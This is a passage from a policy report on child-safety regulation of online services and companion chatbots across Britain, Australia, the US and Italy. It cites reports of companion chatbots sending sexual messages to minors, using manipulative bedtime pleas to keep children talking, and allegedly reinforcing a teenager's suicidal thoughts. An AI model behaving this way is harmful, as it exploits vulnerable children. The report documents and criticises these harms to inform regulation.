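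| 15- to 17-year-olds who used a leading dating app that month | 12% | 12% |

The second and third rows show different trends. When interviewers read out a list of harmful content, as many young people as before said they had seen some, but fewer described being upset by something inappropriate. The list included bullying and hateful content as well as the material for which the Act can require age checks. The figures therefore reflect all the child safety duties, including those on moderation and recommendation systems, and are a poor test of the checks alone.

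Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) followed in October. It covered the first nine months of the duties and found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). The headline of William's Press Association account, *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (2026), goes further than that finding, because the share of minors who see any harmful content could stay the same while each of them sees less of it or sees milder examples.

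The dating apps are a cleaner test because they are supposed to keep out everyone under 18. In December 2025, teenagers aged 15 to 17 who opened one of the three biggest apps spent an average of between one and four hours on it that month, so some were evidently getting in. The December sample had only 118 teenagers, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. But the apps' age checks had obvious weaknesses. Several used face estimation with no safety margin above 18, and two of the four apps Ofcom examined did not check that the camera was filming a live person. The apps have since begun to fix both problems.

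Four social media companies relied first on age prediction, which is not among Ofcom's seven methods. To check whether the prediction models were missing minors, Ofcom compared the number of users each company said received its protections for minors with its own estimate of how many minors used the service. For some companies, the reported number was consistently much lower. Part of the gap may come from people who browse without logging in, because Ofcom's estimates included them and the companies' figures generally did not. Ofcom still concluded that some models may be missing a significant proportion of minors. It told companies to switch methods or prove that theirs worked, and it opened a formal investigation of TikTok (Ofcom).

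A regulator could make the same comparison for a chatbot company that uses age prediction, as OpenAI does, if it could compel the company to hand over the numbers.

### VPNs and other ways around the checks

The number of people of all ages in Britain using a VPN app each day rose from about 1.2 million before the July 2025 deadline to about 2.2 million afterwards. A survey in March 2026 found that a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% had done so to reach material or features meant for older users. In another survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around a strong age check, and 5% had done it in the past year.

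Ofcom describes circumvention as apparently low but cautions that teenagers may not admit to it. That caveat deserves some weight, since the question asks them to admit breaking a rule. Even so, the browsing data suggest that teenagers often do not need a VPN because they can choose another site.

Minors can also pass age checks by using an adult's face or a shared account. A parent or older sibling may agree to sit in front of the camera, which better cameras will not prevent, and a shared account may already have passed. Some people reportedly fooled face estimation on Reddit and Discord with pictures of an adult video game character. The trade association for age-check vendors says such tricks usually succeed only where a service has weakened its safeguards. The association has an interest in saying so, but the dating apps without live-camera checks are consistent with its claim.

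### Which chatbots the British law covered

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines and for services where users see one another's posts. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, a chatbot fell outside the Act if users could interact only with the chatbot, it did not search multiple websites or databases, and it could not generate pornography. The Act's age-check duties also exclude text-only pornographic content, so a companion chatbot that could write sexual scenes but not generate images of them could escape those duties.

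These categories have little to do with how risky a companion is. Rauh and colleagues examined five popular companion apps, chosen partly by searching Google's British and Irish app stores. Replika gives each user a single companion. Linky has a marketplace of characters and shows messages that appear to come from other people, and its opening screen included character descriptions that suggested incest. Linky would probably count as a service where users encounter one another's material, and Replika's private chats probably would not, but the researchers found manipulative design in all five apps. If Nora, the 12-year-old with the false birth year, were British, the Act might cover her app because other users had published characters on it, but it would not cover the same text conversation on a single-companion app.

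The gap became a political problem in early 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made and shared sexualised fake images of women and children. Ofcom could investigate X, the social network where the images circulated, but admitted that its powers over the chatbot were limited (Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*). On 16 February the government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content (Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks*, 2026).

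Critics in the House of Lords thought the promise too narrow. Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, objected that the government's amendment did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal content. She added that the police do not treat a chatbot as a person, "meaning that there is no perpetrator to pursue" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The limit to illegal content matters for companion chatbots. If a chatbot promises to keep a child's suicidal thoughts secret, that is dangerous but not obviously a crime, and pleading with the child not to leave at bedtime certainly isn't one.

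On 18 March the Lords voted for a harsher remedy, which would have made it a criminal offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain content. The government preferred to extend the existing regulatory system, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, gave ministers power to extend that system through regulations. A second law that month, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, lets them restrict minors' access to particular services and features, even if no illegal content is involved.

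In June, ministers announced how they would use the second power. Chatbots designed to simulate romantic or sexual relationships will have to enforce a minimum age of 18, and every other chatbot will have to restrict similar "intimate functionalities" for minors (Wilson Sonsini's *UK Announces Social Media Ban and Broader Online Restrictions*, 2026). Ministers also announced a ban on certain social media for under-16s. Inside Global Tech's *Online Safety in the UK* (2026) reports that the government planned to put the first regulations to Parliament by the end of 2026, with protections starting in spring 2027.

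The rule on intimate features would cover general assistants, which the age limit for romantic apps would not. It would also affect far more people than the pornography checks. Eight in ten British children and two-thirds of adults now use AI chatbots, some of them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). If companies decide to check every user's age, most of the country will have to go through a check. Companies could avoid this by turning intimate features off by default and checking only users who ask for them. Five of the social media services in Ofcom's study already do this with adult material, and only a small proportion of their users have had to complete a check.

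### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social networks, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law does not punish children or parents, and parents cannot consent to an exception. A company may ask for government ID only if it also offers another way to prove age.

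The rule applies to accounts, so a 14-year-old can still watch public YouTube videos without logging in. She cannot post or receive notifications, which removes some of the pressure to return. She also loses any protective settings that come with a teenager's account.

In January 2026 the Australian government said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, some probably unused. The figure shows that companies acted quickly, but not how many children stopped using social media. Many evidently did not. According to Newswav's *How will under 16s be banned from social media in the UK*, three in five 12- to 15-year-olds had got around the restrictions. Both figures can be true, because a child who loses an account can open another with an earlier birth year.

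The British government concluded that its own ban needs stronger checks. Stronger checks may help, but that is a prediction, and the results from the dating apps and the shortage of identity documents among 16-year-olds are reasons for caution. Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) in October to inform Parliament's decision.

Some teenagers who lose their social media accounts may also spend more time with chatbots, which the Australian minimum age does not cover. Neither the count of removed accounts nor the evasion figure shows whether this has happened.

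### Australia's codes for AI companions

Australia regulates companion chatbots through industry codes. Trade associations draft the codes, which bind the whole industry once the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registers them. The codes that took effect on 9 March 2026 require age checks before a companion chatbot gives a user access to sexually explicit material, and also address conversations that encourage self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. A breach can cost a company up to A$49.5 million.

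The codes address the harm in Nora's case better than the original British Act did, because they apply to what a chatbot produces in a private conversation and don't depend on whether other users are present. They would directly cover the sexual messages, but a code about restricted material would be harder to apply to her companion's complaints of loneliness at bedtime.

In October 2025, before the codes began, the commissioner sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. They had to explain how they protected children from sexual content and from material about suicide and self-harm. The FTC had put similar questions to seven companies a month earlier, but only Character.AI's maker was on both lists. The Australian notices therefore reached smaller specialist companies that the American inquiry had missed, including the maker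 of Nomi, one of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined. Companies describe their own safeguards in response to such notices, so a regulator still has to compare those descriptions with what the chatbots do.

### Breaches and lost anonymity

The best-known leak from an age-check system came through its appeals process. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, disclosed a breach at 5CA, a customer service contractor. The breach may have exposed photographs of government ID that about 70,000 users had submitted so that staff could review appeals about their age. Adults whom a face scan mistakes for minors are the most likely to need such an appeal, so a scan had probably already misjudged the people at risk. The age-check vendors' trade association told Ofcom that the contractor's system was not designed for sensitive data and that collecting less of it would have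 reduced the damage.

An article by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, repeats a vendor's list of other leaks, including a billion records at the identity-checking company IDMerit and 72,000 at the dating-safety app Tea. These leaks show what can happen to stored identity data, but they shouldn't be counted as harms of age laws. Tea collected selfies to confirm that its users were women, and companies buy identity checks from firms like IDMerit for many purposes besides age. The article also cites Georgia Tech researchers who found that some age-check vendors passed personal information to companies the user had never dealt with. That finding bears more directly on age laws, because the vendors shared the data themselves, without a hack.

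Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reply that companies must obey both online safety and privacy law and may not sacrifice one for the other. A company should collect only what it needs to establish an age or age range, use it for nothing else and limit how long it keeps it. Many of the services Ofcom studied reported doing so. One pornography site's vendor keeps face images and documents for at most an hour, two social networks process face images on the user's own device, and several sites receive only a pass or fail result. These are the companies' own accounts, given in response to legal demands for information. The regulators describe a good system, but a user asked for a passport cannot easily tell whether the service follows these rules.

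Many users don't take the risk. Among people who had given up online pornography because of concerns about proving their age, 71% said they did not trust the outside companies that do the checking. A pass-or-fail result protects anonymity fairly well if the vendor deletes everything else, but users who don't believe it will may still stay away. The effect could be stronger for companion apps, because a leak that tied a passport to six weeks of confessions would be much worse than an embarrassing record of a visit to a pornography site.

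### Adults who turn back, and services that leave

On the services Ofcom studied, an average of 58% of users who completed an age check passed. The other 42% were either minors or adults who looked too young to clear the safety margin, and Ofcom could not tell how many of them then passed by another method. The 42% is an average across very different services, so it is not an error rate, but it does suggest that users often face a second step.

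Other adults never start the age check. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% of adults said they had watched less pornography since the checks began. Some of them may be glad of that, but the loss would be clearer if the same reluctance kept lonely adults from a legal service they value more, such as a companion chatbot they talk to every evening. Nobody appears to have measured how many adults would give up a companion rather than prove their age.

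Since 2 February 2026, Pornhub has refused new registrations from Britain, so adults who didn't already have an account can't get one even if they can prove their age. Small dating services and their trade body told Ofcom that the cost of checks could push companies to leave the market or block British users. Some direct experience supported these warnings, but few respondents gave figures. The ten sites in the pornography top 100 that block British users are firmer evidence that some companies would rather lose those users than check their ages.

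The median age check cost about 6 pence, and no service in Ofcom's sample paid more than 30 pence per check on average. Free, advertising-funded sites lost much more money from the visitors they lost. Companion apps are better placed to limit both costs. They already need accounts to remember their users, and one check can serve for as long as the account lasts. At the median price, an app with a million British users would spend about £60,000 to check each of them once. Many companion apps also sell subscriptions, and Ofcom notes that a credit card check adds little trouble for customers who have already entered a card to pay. A small developer with a free app and no income would find the checks harder to afford, but would lose only non-paying users by blocking Britain.

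## Britain's Children's Code and the California law modelled on it

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, came into force in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. California passed a law modelled on it in 2022, but federal courts have blocked much of that law. The courts' reasons matter for companion chatbots because rules about a chatbot's design often regulate what it says.

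### The 15 British standards

Section 123 of the UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018* required the Information Commissioner, who heads the data protection regulator (the ICO), to write the code. It covers online services that children are likely to use. DCMS's *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020), from the ministry then responsible for digital policy, mentions apps, connected toys, search engines, social media and online games. A "child" is anyone under 18, according to the business guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*. The code therefore protects teenagers, whom COPPA leaves out, and it applies even if a company doesn't know its users' ages.

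The ICO's *Age appropriate design* lists 15 standards, which fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Standards |
|---|---|
| Judging risks and ages | Best interests of the child; data protection impact assessments; age appropriate application |
| Limiting the use of data | Detrimental use of data; data minimisation; data sharing; geolocation; profiling |
| Settings and design | Default settings; nudge techniques; connected toys and devices |
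| Information and control | Transparency; policies and community standards; parental controls; online tools |

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of how a product will use personal data, what harm that could do and how the company will reduce it. The standard on "age appropriate application" lets companies either establish users' ages with a level of certainty that suits the risks or give everyone the protections meant for children. The standard on nudges forbids design tricks that lead children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings.

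The ICO cannot fine a company merely for ignoring the code. Woods (2019) explains in *Age-appropriate design* that the regulator must take the code into account when it decides whether a service has obeyed data protection law. Fines for breaking that law can reach £17 million or 4% of global turnover, according to the ICO's *Background to the Children's Code*. Because the code rests on data protection law, it would apply to a companion chatbot's stored memory of the medicine Nora takes, and to the use of that memory to keep her talking, but much less to a cruel or sexual reply that uses no personal data.

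### What companies changed

Several large companies changed their products shortly before the code's deadline in September 2021. YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, Instagram made young teenagers' new accounts private by default, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner, counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024. The annual number peaked at 42 in 2021.

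The timing suggests that the code had an effect, although other governments were also pressing the same companies. Wood had helped to run the regulator that wrote the code, so he was not a neutral judge of it. A count also gives adding a minor tool the same weight as making accounts private by default, and it does not measure whether children were better off.

### Fines for using children's data

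The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023, less than half of the £27 million it had first proposed. It estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 had used the app in 2020 despite the minimum age, and found that TikTok had used their data without parental consent. The conduct predated the code, so the ICO relied on general data protection law.

In February 2026 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined Reddit £14.47 million and MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, about £247,000. It found that both companies had used under-13s' data unlawfully and had failed to assess the risks to children. Neither had checked ages properly. In these cases, unlike under COPPA, failing to find out users' ages was part of the violation.

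### The inquiry into Snap's My AI

The ICO has also investigated My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, which had 21 million monthly users in Britain in May 2023. My AI runs on OpenAI's models and stores summaries of earlier conversations. An internal Snap document described it as an "AI best friend". According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap began considering such a feature in January 2023. It completed its first impact assessment on 24 February and released My AI to paying subscribers three days later. All British users had access by 19 April. In the first weeks, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35% of My AI's daily users but about 25% of the subscribers who opened Snapchat each day.

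In each of its first four assessments, Snap recorded that the risk to teenagers would still be "high" after its safeguards, and marked that risk as "accepted". British law requires a company that reaches this conclusion to consult the ICO before it starts using the data, but Snap had not done so. In October 2023 the ICO announced a provisional finding that the assessment Snap made before launch was inadequate, particularly about children (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). It threatened to make Snap stop using British users' data for My AI until the company produced a better assessment.

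Snap replied that the "high" rating was a mistake. A senior executive said in a formal statement that the company had settled on "medium", but staff had recorded the wrong rating and repeated it in later versions. The ICO accepted this, though it observed that Snap had made the same important error four times in a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous". The ICO also noticed that Snap had removed a warning against sharing sensitive information from the notice shown to new users, without explaining why.

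Snap submitted a fifth assessment on 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the launch. It analysed seven risks, including the risk that teenagers might overshare, rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. It also listed safeguards specific to teenagers. Snap tells OpenAI's model whether a user is under 18, based on the lower of the user's stated and estimated ages, so that the replies suit the user. Parents could see whether their teenager was using My AI, and Snap later let them switch it off. The ICO found that this assessment met the legal requirements and closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

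The inquiry led Snap to produce a far better risk assessment and probably some better safeguards. But the ICO judged only whether Snap had analysed the risks, not whether its conclusions were correct. Snap had concluded that people would if anything be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine. The ICO made no finding on this claim, though surveys in which minors report discussing their health and feelings with AI give reason to doubt it. The ICO also did not examine what My AI told teenagers. Risk assessments for companion chatbots would be more useful if companies had to include test results, such as how often the chatbot flirted with an account registered to a 14-year-old.

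In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told other companies to address data protection risks before releasing their products. Snap had released its own product before addressing them and kept it on the market throughout the investigation.

### California's version

The California legislature passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously in 2022. Like the British code, it covers services that under-18s are likely to use. A company would have to write an impact assessment for each such service, plan how to reduce the risks, and make high privacy settings the default. It would also have to estimate users' ages or give all users the protections meant for children. The Act restricts how companies use children's data and bans harmful "dark patterns", interface designs that undermine a person's ability to choose. Penalties are up to $2,500 per child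 for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

California's drafters went beyond the British text in ways that later caused trouble. They told companies to assess whether a design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", which turned a privacy document into one about speech. They also forbade "materially detrimental" uses of data without defining the term, whereas the British standard on detrimental uses refers companies to industry codes, other regulations and government advice.

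NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued the state in December 2022, before the Act took effect. The case is called *NetChoice v. Bonta*, after California's attorney general.

### How American judges test a law that affects speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech or force people to speak. A judge first asks whether a law affects speech at all. If the law singles out speech because of its subject or message, the judge normally applies strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive method would work.

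A law usually faces intermediate scrutiny if it burdens speech only as a side effect, or if it burdens speech regardless of the message. The state must show that the law serves an important interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. Courts are even more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, such as its fees.

How much a company must prove also depends on how it sues. NetChoice brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to block a provision for everyone. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court stressed that a facial challenger must consider everything the law covers and show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A company that challenges only the law's application to itself has less to prove.

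### Four rulings in *NetChoice v. Bonta*

In September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman, of the federal trial court in San Jose, blocked the entire Act. She found that all the provisions NetChoice challenged would probably fail even the less strict test for commercial speech.

In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, kept only part of that block. Its decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) held that the impact assessments probably violated the First Amendment, because the state was forcing companies to give an opinion on the controversial question of what might harm children and then to shield children from that material on its behalf. The judges cited an American Civil Liberties Union warning that "potentially harmful" material could include mental health forums and news about war or school shootings. They also thought California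 had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary filters and teaching parents to use them.

The Ninth Circuit left open whether California could require a narrower risk assessment, covering only the features that prolong children's use of a product and the sensitive data it collects. Those are two of the main concerns about companion chatbots, so a state could require a company to assess its notifications and stored memories without asking it to judge which topics are bad for children.

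Judge Freeman of the Northern District of California blocked the whole Act again on 13 March 2025 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). She reasoned that a company could not tell whether children were likely to use its service without considering the service's content, such as whether it had cartoons or games, and that every duty in the Act therefore depended on the content of speech.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected this reasoning in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* on 12 March 2026. It noted that the Act can apply to a service simply because many of its users are under 18, which might include ride-hailing or payment apps, and that NetChoice had offered no evidence about such services. The court also lifted the block on the age estimation provision. It saw no proof that estimating ages restricts speech, since the provision does not tell companies what they may publish. A company can also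 avoid estimating ages by giving all users the protections children get.

But the judges kept the block on the ban on dark patterns and on four limits on the use of children's data, because these provisions were too vague. Steering a child towards an abuser is clearly "materially detrimental", but the judges doubted that a company could tell whether the phrase also covered lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. Some of the data limits had exceptions for practices in "the best interests of children". Family courts apply a similar phrase to one child whose circumstances they know, whereas a company would have to apply it to millions of children.

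Both sides called the ruling a victory. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the state, described the decision as a rebuke to NetChoice in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). NetChoice is right about the individual provisions, but EPIC has the better argument about the Act as a whole, since the court lifted the general block and revived duties such as private default settings. However, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that California agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the case, so the Act could remain unenforced if NetChoice tries again to block it. The firm adds that other states' design codes use the same vague terms.

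### Age checks for pornography

The U.S. Supreme Court was more favourable to age checks in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. On 27 June 2025, it upheld a Texas law that requires certain websites with sexually explicit material to verify that visitors are at least 18. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*.

The majority reasoned that states may keep minors away from sexual material that is obscene for them, even when adults have a right to see it. Since minors have no right to the material, a state may also require proof of age. Adults have to prove their age too, but the majority considered this a side effect and applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, thought strict scrutiny should apply because the law singles out speech by its content.

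*Paxton* does not extend easily to other material. *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, from the free speech group FIRE, ties the easier test to speech that is obscene for minors. Minors have a right to most other speech, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling them violent video games. A state could therefore probably require an age check before a companion chatbot writes explicit sexual scenes. *Paxton* gives much less support to a law that keeps a 15-year-old from discussing her parents' divorce with a chatbot, and it may not cover flirting that never becomes explicit.

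### Social media, app stores and warning labels

Courts disagree about age laws for services that carry mostly lawful material. The Ninth Circuit listed rulings by trial judges in Georgia, Mississippi, Ohio, Texas, Arkansas and Utah that found social media laws singled out speech by its content. But in June 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Ohio sided with the state over its law requiring a parent's consent before under-16s can open social media accounts. Techdirt, the site where Masnick and Gellis write, blamed the decision on "moral panic" and had earlier warned that *Paxton* would be extended beyond pornography.

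The Ninth Circuit has also distinguished between features of the same product. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act restricts personalised feeds for minors. In September 2025, the court let most of the Act stand in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a separate case with the same name. The judges did not think a law about personalised feeds was necessarily a law about content. But they blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because it singled out a particular kind of information.

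App store laws move the age check to the point of download. Texas passed one that would make Apple and Google verify every customer's age and get a parent's consent for each app a minor downloads. Judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, and Texas appealed. He compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. His comparison shows the weakness of such a broad law, which would apply the same age and consent rules to a dictionary app as to a sexual companion.

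Laws that require health warnings have done badly in court. In the *Paxton* litigation, a lower appeals court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites but struck down the health warnings the state wanted them to display, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court ruling shifts ground on online age verification and free speech*. A judge has also blocked Colorado's warnings for social media (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). Opponents challenged a similar California law in October 2026 (Bilyk (2026), *No 1st Amend exception for CA*). NetChoice sued over New York's law in November, and Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, objects that the state is forcing websites to speak for it. A notice that a companion is software should be easier to defend than a warning that companions damage teenagers' mental health, because the notice states a plain fact,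 while most of the evidence for the damage is correlational.

New York's numerical limits on age-check errors are now at risk too. NetChoice has asked a court to block the SAFE for Kids Act, the law behind those limits, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026).

### Whether a chatbot's words count as speech

A chatbot company can object that a rule about its product's replies regulates speech. The best-known ruling on that argument came in May 2025, in a Florida lawsuit against the maker of Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. She refused, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.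 But she did let the company assert its users' own right to receive speech.

Conway did not decide that chatbot output lacks protection, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the question. A company could argue that its staff shape the output through training and instructions, much as an editor shapes a magazine. An opponent could reply that nobody at the company chose, or even knew about, the particular sentence that a teenager read. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody* about platforms that leave content decisions to AI.

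As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a statute written for companion chatbots. The nearest challenge is xAI's lawsuit, filed in July, to block a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Techdirt, where Masnick and Gellis publish, condemned the tools but considered the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

### The duties that have survived so far

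Most of these rulings decided only whether a law could operate while a lawsuit continued, so later evidence could change the results.

| Duty | State | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check ages before showing pornography | Texas | Upheld, 2025 |
| Estimate ages, or protect every user | California | Block lifted, 2026 |
| Restrict personalised feeds for minors | California | Mostly allowed, 2025 |
| Get a parent's consent for social media accounts | Ohio | Upheld on appeal, 2026 |
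| Hide like counts from minors by default | California | Blocked, 2025 |
| Assess and reduce exposure to harmful material | California | Blocked, 2024 |
| Avoid "materially detrimental" data uses and dark patterns | California | Blocked as vague, 2026 |
| Display health warnings | Texas, Colorado | Blocked |

Duties about ages, settings and product features have fared better in court than duties that require a judgement about content. A state would therefore find it easier to defend a law that limits a companion app's notifications or requires the app to let minors erase the chatbot's memory of them. It could also use the reasoning in *Paxton* to defend a ban on explicit sexual replies to minors.

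A companion chatbot's plea for a child to stay at bedtime is harder to regulate. A ban on "manipulative" goodnight messages could fail as California's ban on dark patterns did, because companies could not tell which messages it covered. A state could instead forbid a companion to tell minors that it is lonely or hurt when they leave. Companies would understand that rule, but it would single out messages by their content, which invites strict scrutiny. The state would have to argue that such a message is a device for prolonging use, like autoplay, and does not express anyone's ideas. The Ninth Circuit said in 2024 that it was unclear whether a dark pattern counts as protected speech.

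States can avoid some of this difficulty by settling with companies, because a company can agree to restrictions that a legislature may not be able to impose. Meta's settlement requires it to hide like counts from minors nationwide, less than a year after the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring this by law.

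## Replika and Character.AI: two companion apps under pressure over minors

Companies sometimes restrict minors' use of chatbots without a settlement or a new statute. Replika's maker introduced new age checks after an Italian regulator intervened in 2023. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s chat freely with its characters, and two months later Meta announced that it would withdraw its AI characters from teenagers. When these companies acted, no court had found any of them liable for what a chatbot had told a minor.

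### Italy's order against Replika

Luka, a San Francisco company, makes Replika. On 2 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop using the personal data of people in Italy. A companion chatbot cannot reply without using what someone types, so the order effectively closed the service there. Luka blocked Italian users from its app and website.

According to the Garante's final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), on the day of the order Replika asked new users for a name, email address and gender, but not an age. It did not block people who said they were minors, and some of its replies were clearly unsuitable for them. Luka maintained that its mobile app had already turned away under-18s, but the Garante found no age check.

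The Garante also found that Luka had used data unlawfully. European data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each way it uses personal data, and to tell people which basis applies. In its privacy policy, Luka listed several bases in general terms but did not link them to particular uses, and it gave none for using data to develop the language model. The policy was available only in English. Because of COPPA, Luka used it to tell children under 13 not to use Replika, but did not tell older teenagers that the app was meant for adults.

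Luka argued that it did not offer Replika to minors. This helped with a charge about minors' consent, which the Garante dropped, but it supported another charge. If the service was only for adults, any data Luka collected from minors was more than the service needed, and European law forbids collecting unnecessary data. COPPA gives a company reason not to learn its users' ages, but the Italian decision requires a company that excludes minors to make a real attempt to keep them out.

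### The age checks Luka added, and the fine

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met six conditions. The conditions included asking every new user's age and imposing a "cooling-off period", so that a minor who was turned away could not immediately enter a different birth date. Luka also had to plan a way to keep out under-18s, possibly by analysing their conversations. Luka reported in July that it had complied. For Italy, it proposed a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content, and it counted the customer's payment card as a further age check.

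The Garante tested the age checks again before its 2025 decision and found them easy to defeat. Users could change their birth date after signing up, so a child who had lied at first could later enter her real age and keep her account. The cooling-off period lasted 24 hours, but a user could avoid it by opening a private browser window and giving another email address, even an invented one. During conversations, the software questioned a user's age only if she stated unambiguously that she was under 18, and then it only asked her to confirm that she was over 18. If Nora had told a Replika that she was in seventh grade, it might not have asked.

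Luka could have found these faults in an afternoon, and they have little to do with the limits of age estimation. The company had told the regulator that the safeguards were in place, so the follow-up test was as important as the original order.

Luka did not respond to the formal charges the Garante sent it in February 2024. The authority fined it €5 million and opened a second investigation, into how Luka trains its model, according to the Garante's *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025. It also gave Luka 30 days to correct the remaining faults. Luka appealed, and no ruling appears to be public.

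A court may overturn Luka's fine. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI, partly for lacking age checks. PPC Land reports that the decision rested almost entirely on one procedural point of European data protection law, with implications for cross-border cases. Luka has made its own cross-border argument, claiming that its staff in the Netherlands made the Dutch regulator responsible for the case. The Garante rejected this because Luka gave no name or address for any Dutch company. The OpenAI ruling doesn't settle whether a court would agree with the Garante.

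Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT in 2023 achieved a good deal even though the fine failed. Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users opt out of training and added an age check. Replika's case only partly supports that argument. Blocking Replika led Luka to add age checks quickly, but they still had many gaps two years later. Luka also kept asking for sensitive information. In their 2026 evaluation, Rauh and colleagues found that Replika gave new users a long survey about their desires and mental health.

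### How users reacted when Replika removed erotic role-play

Within days of the Italian order, users in every country began reporting that their Replikas would no longer take part in erotic role-play, according to The Conversation. Paying subscribers had been able to flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions, which now changed the subject. Luka gave no public explanation at first, but later listed its restrictions on sexual content among the steps it had taken in response to the Garante. The order covered only people in Italy, so removing the feature for adults everywhere else was Luka's choice.

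Many users were distraught, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared users' posts before and after the change and found that it had set off mourning and worsened users' mental health, much as losing a human partner does. Active users they surveyed felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. The researchers attribute the grief to a sense that a different companion had replaced the original. If so, making a companion colder or resetting its memory could have a similar effect.

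The Debrief describes a second study, in which almost all respondents said the removal had damaged their well-being. Both studies share a weakness as evidence about minors. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 101 people with an average age of 31 for their first survey from Reddit forums about Replika. People who join such forums are probably more attached than most users, and a post expressing distress does not show how long the distress lasted. A 14-year-old might recover faster than these adults or much more slowly.

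On 24 March 2023 Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions. A company that excludes minors cannot offer them this remedy. It can only make the ending less abrupt, for example by giving them notice, gradually reducing their time with the chatbot, providing a copy of their conversations and helping them find other support.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide in Florida that February after months of conversations on the app, many of them with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), she alleged that the chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship,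 reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders.

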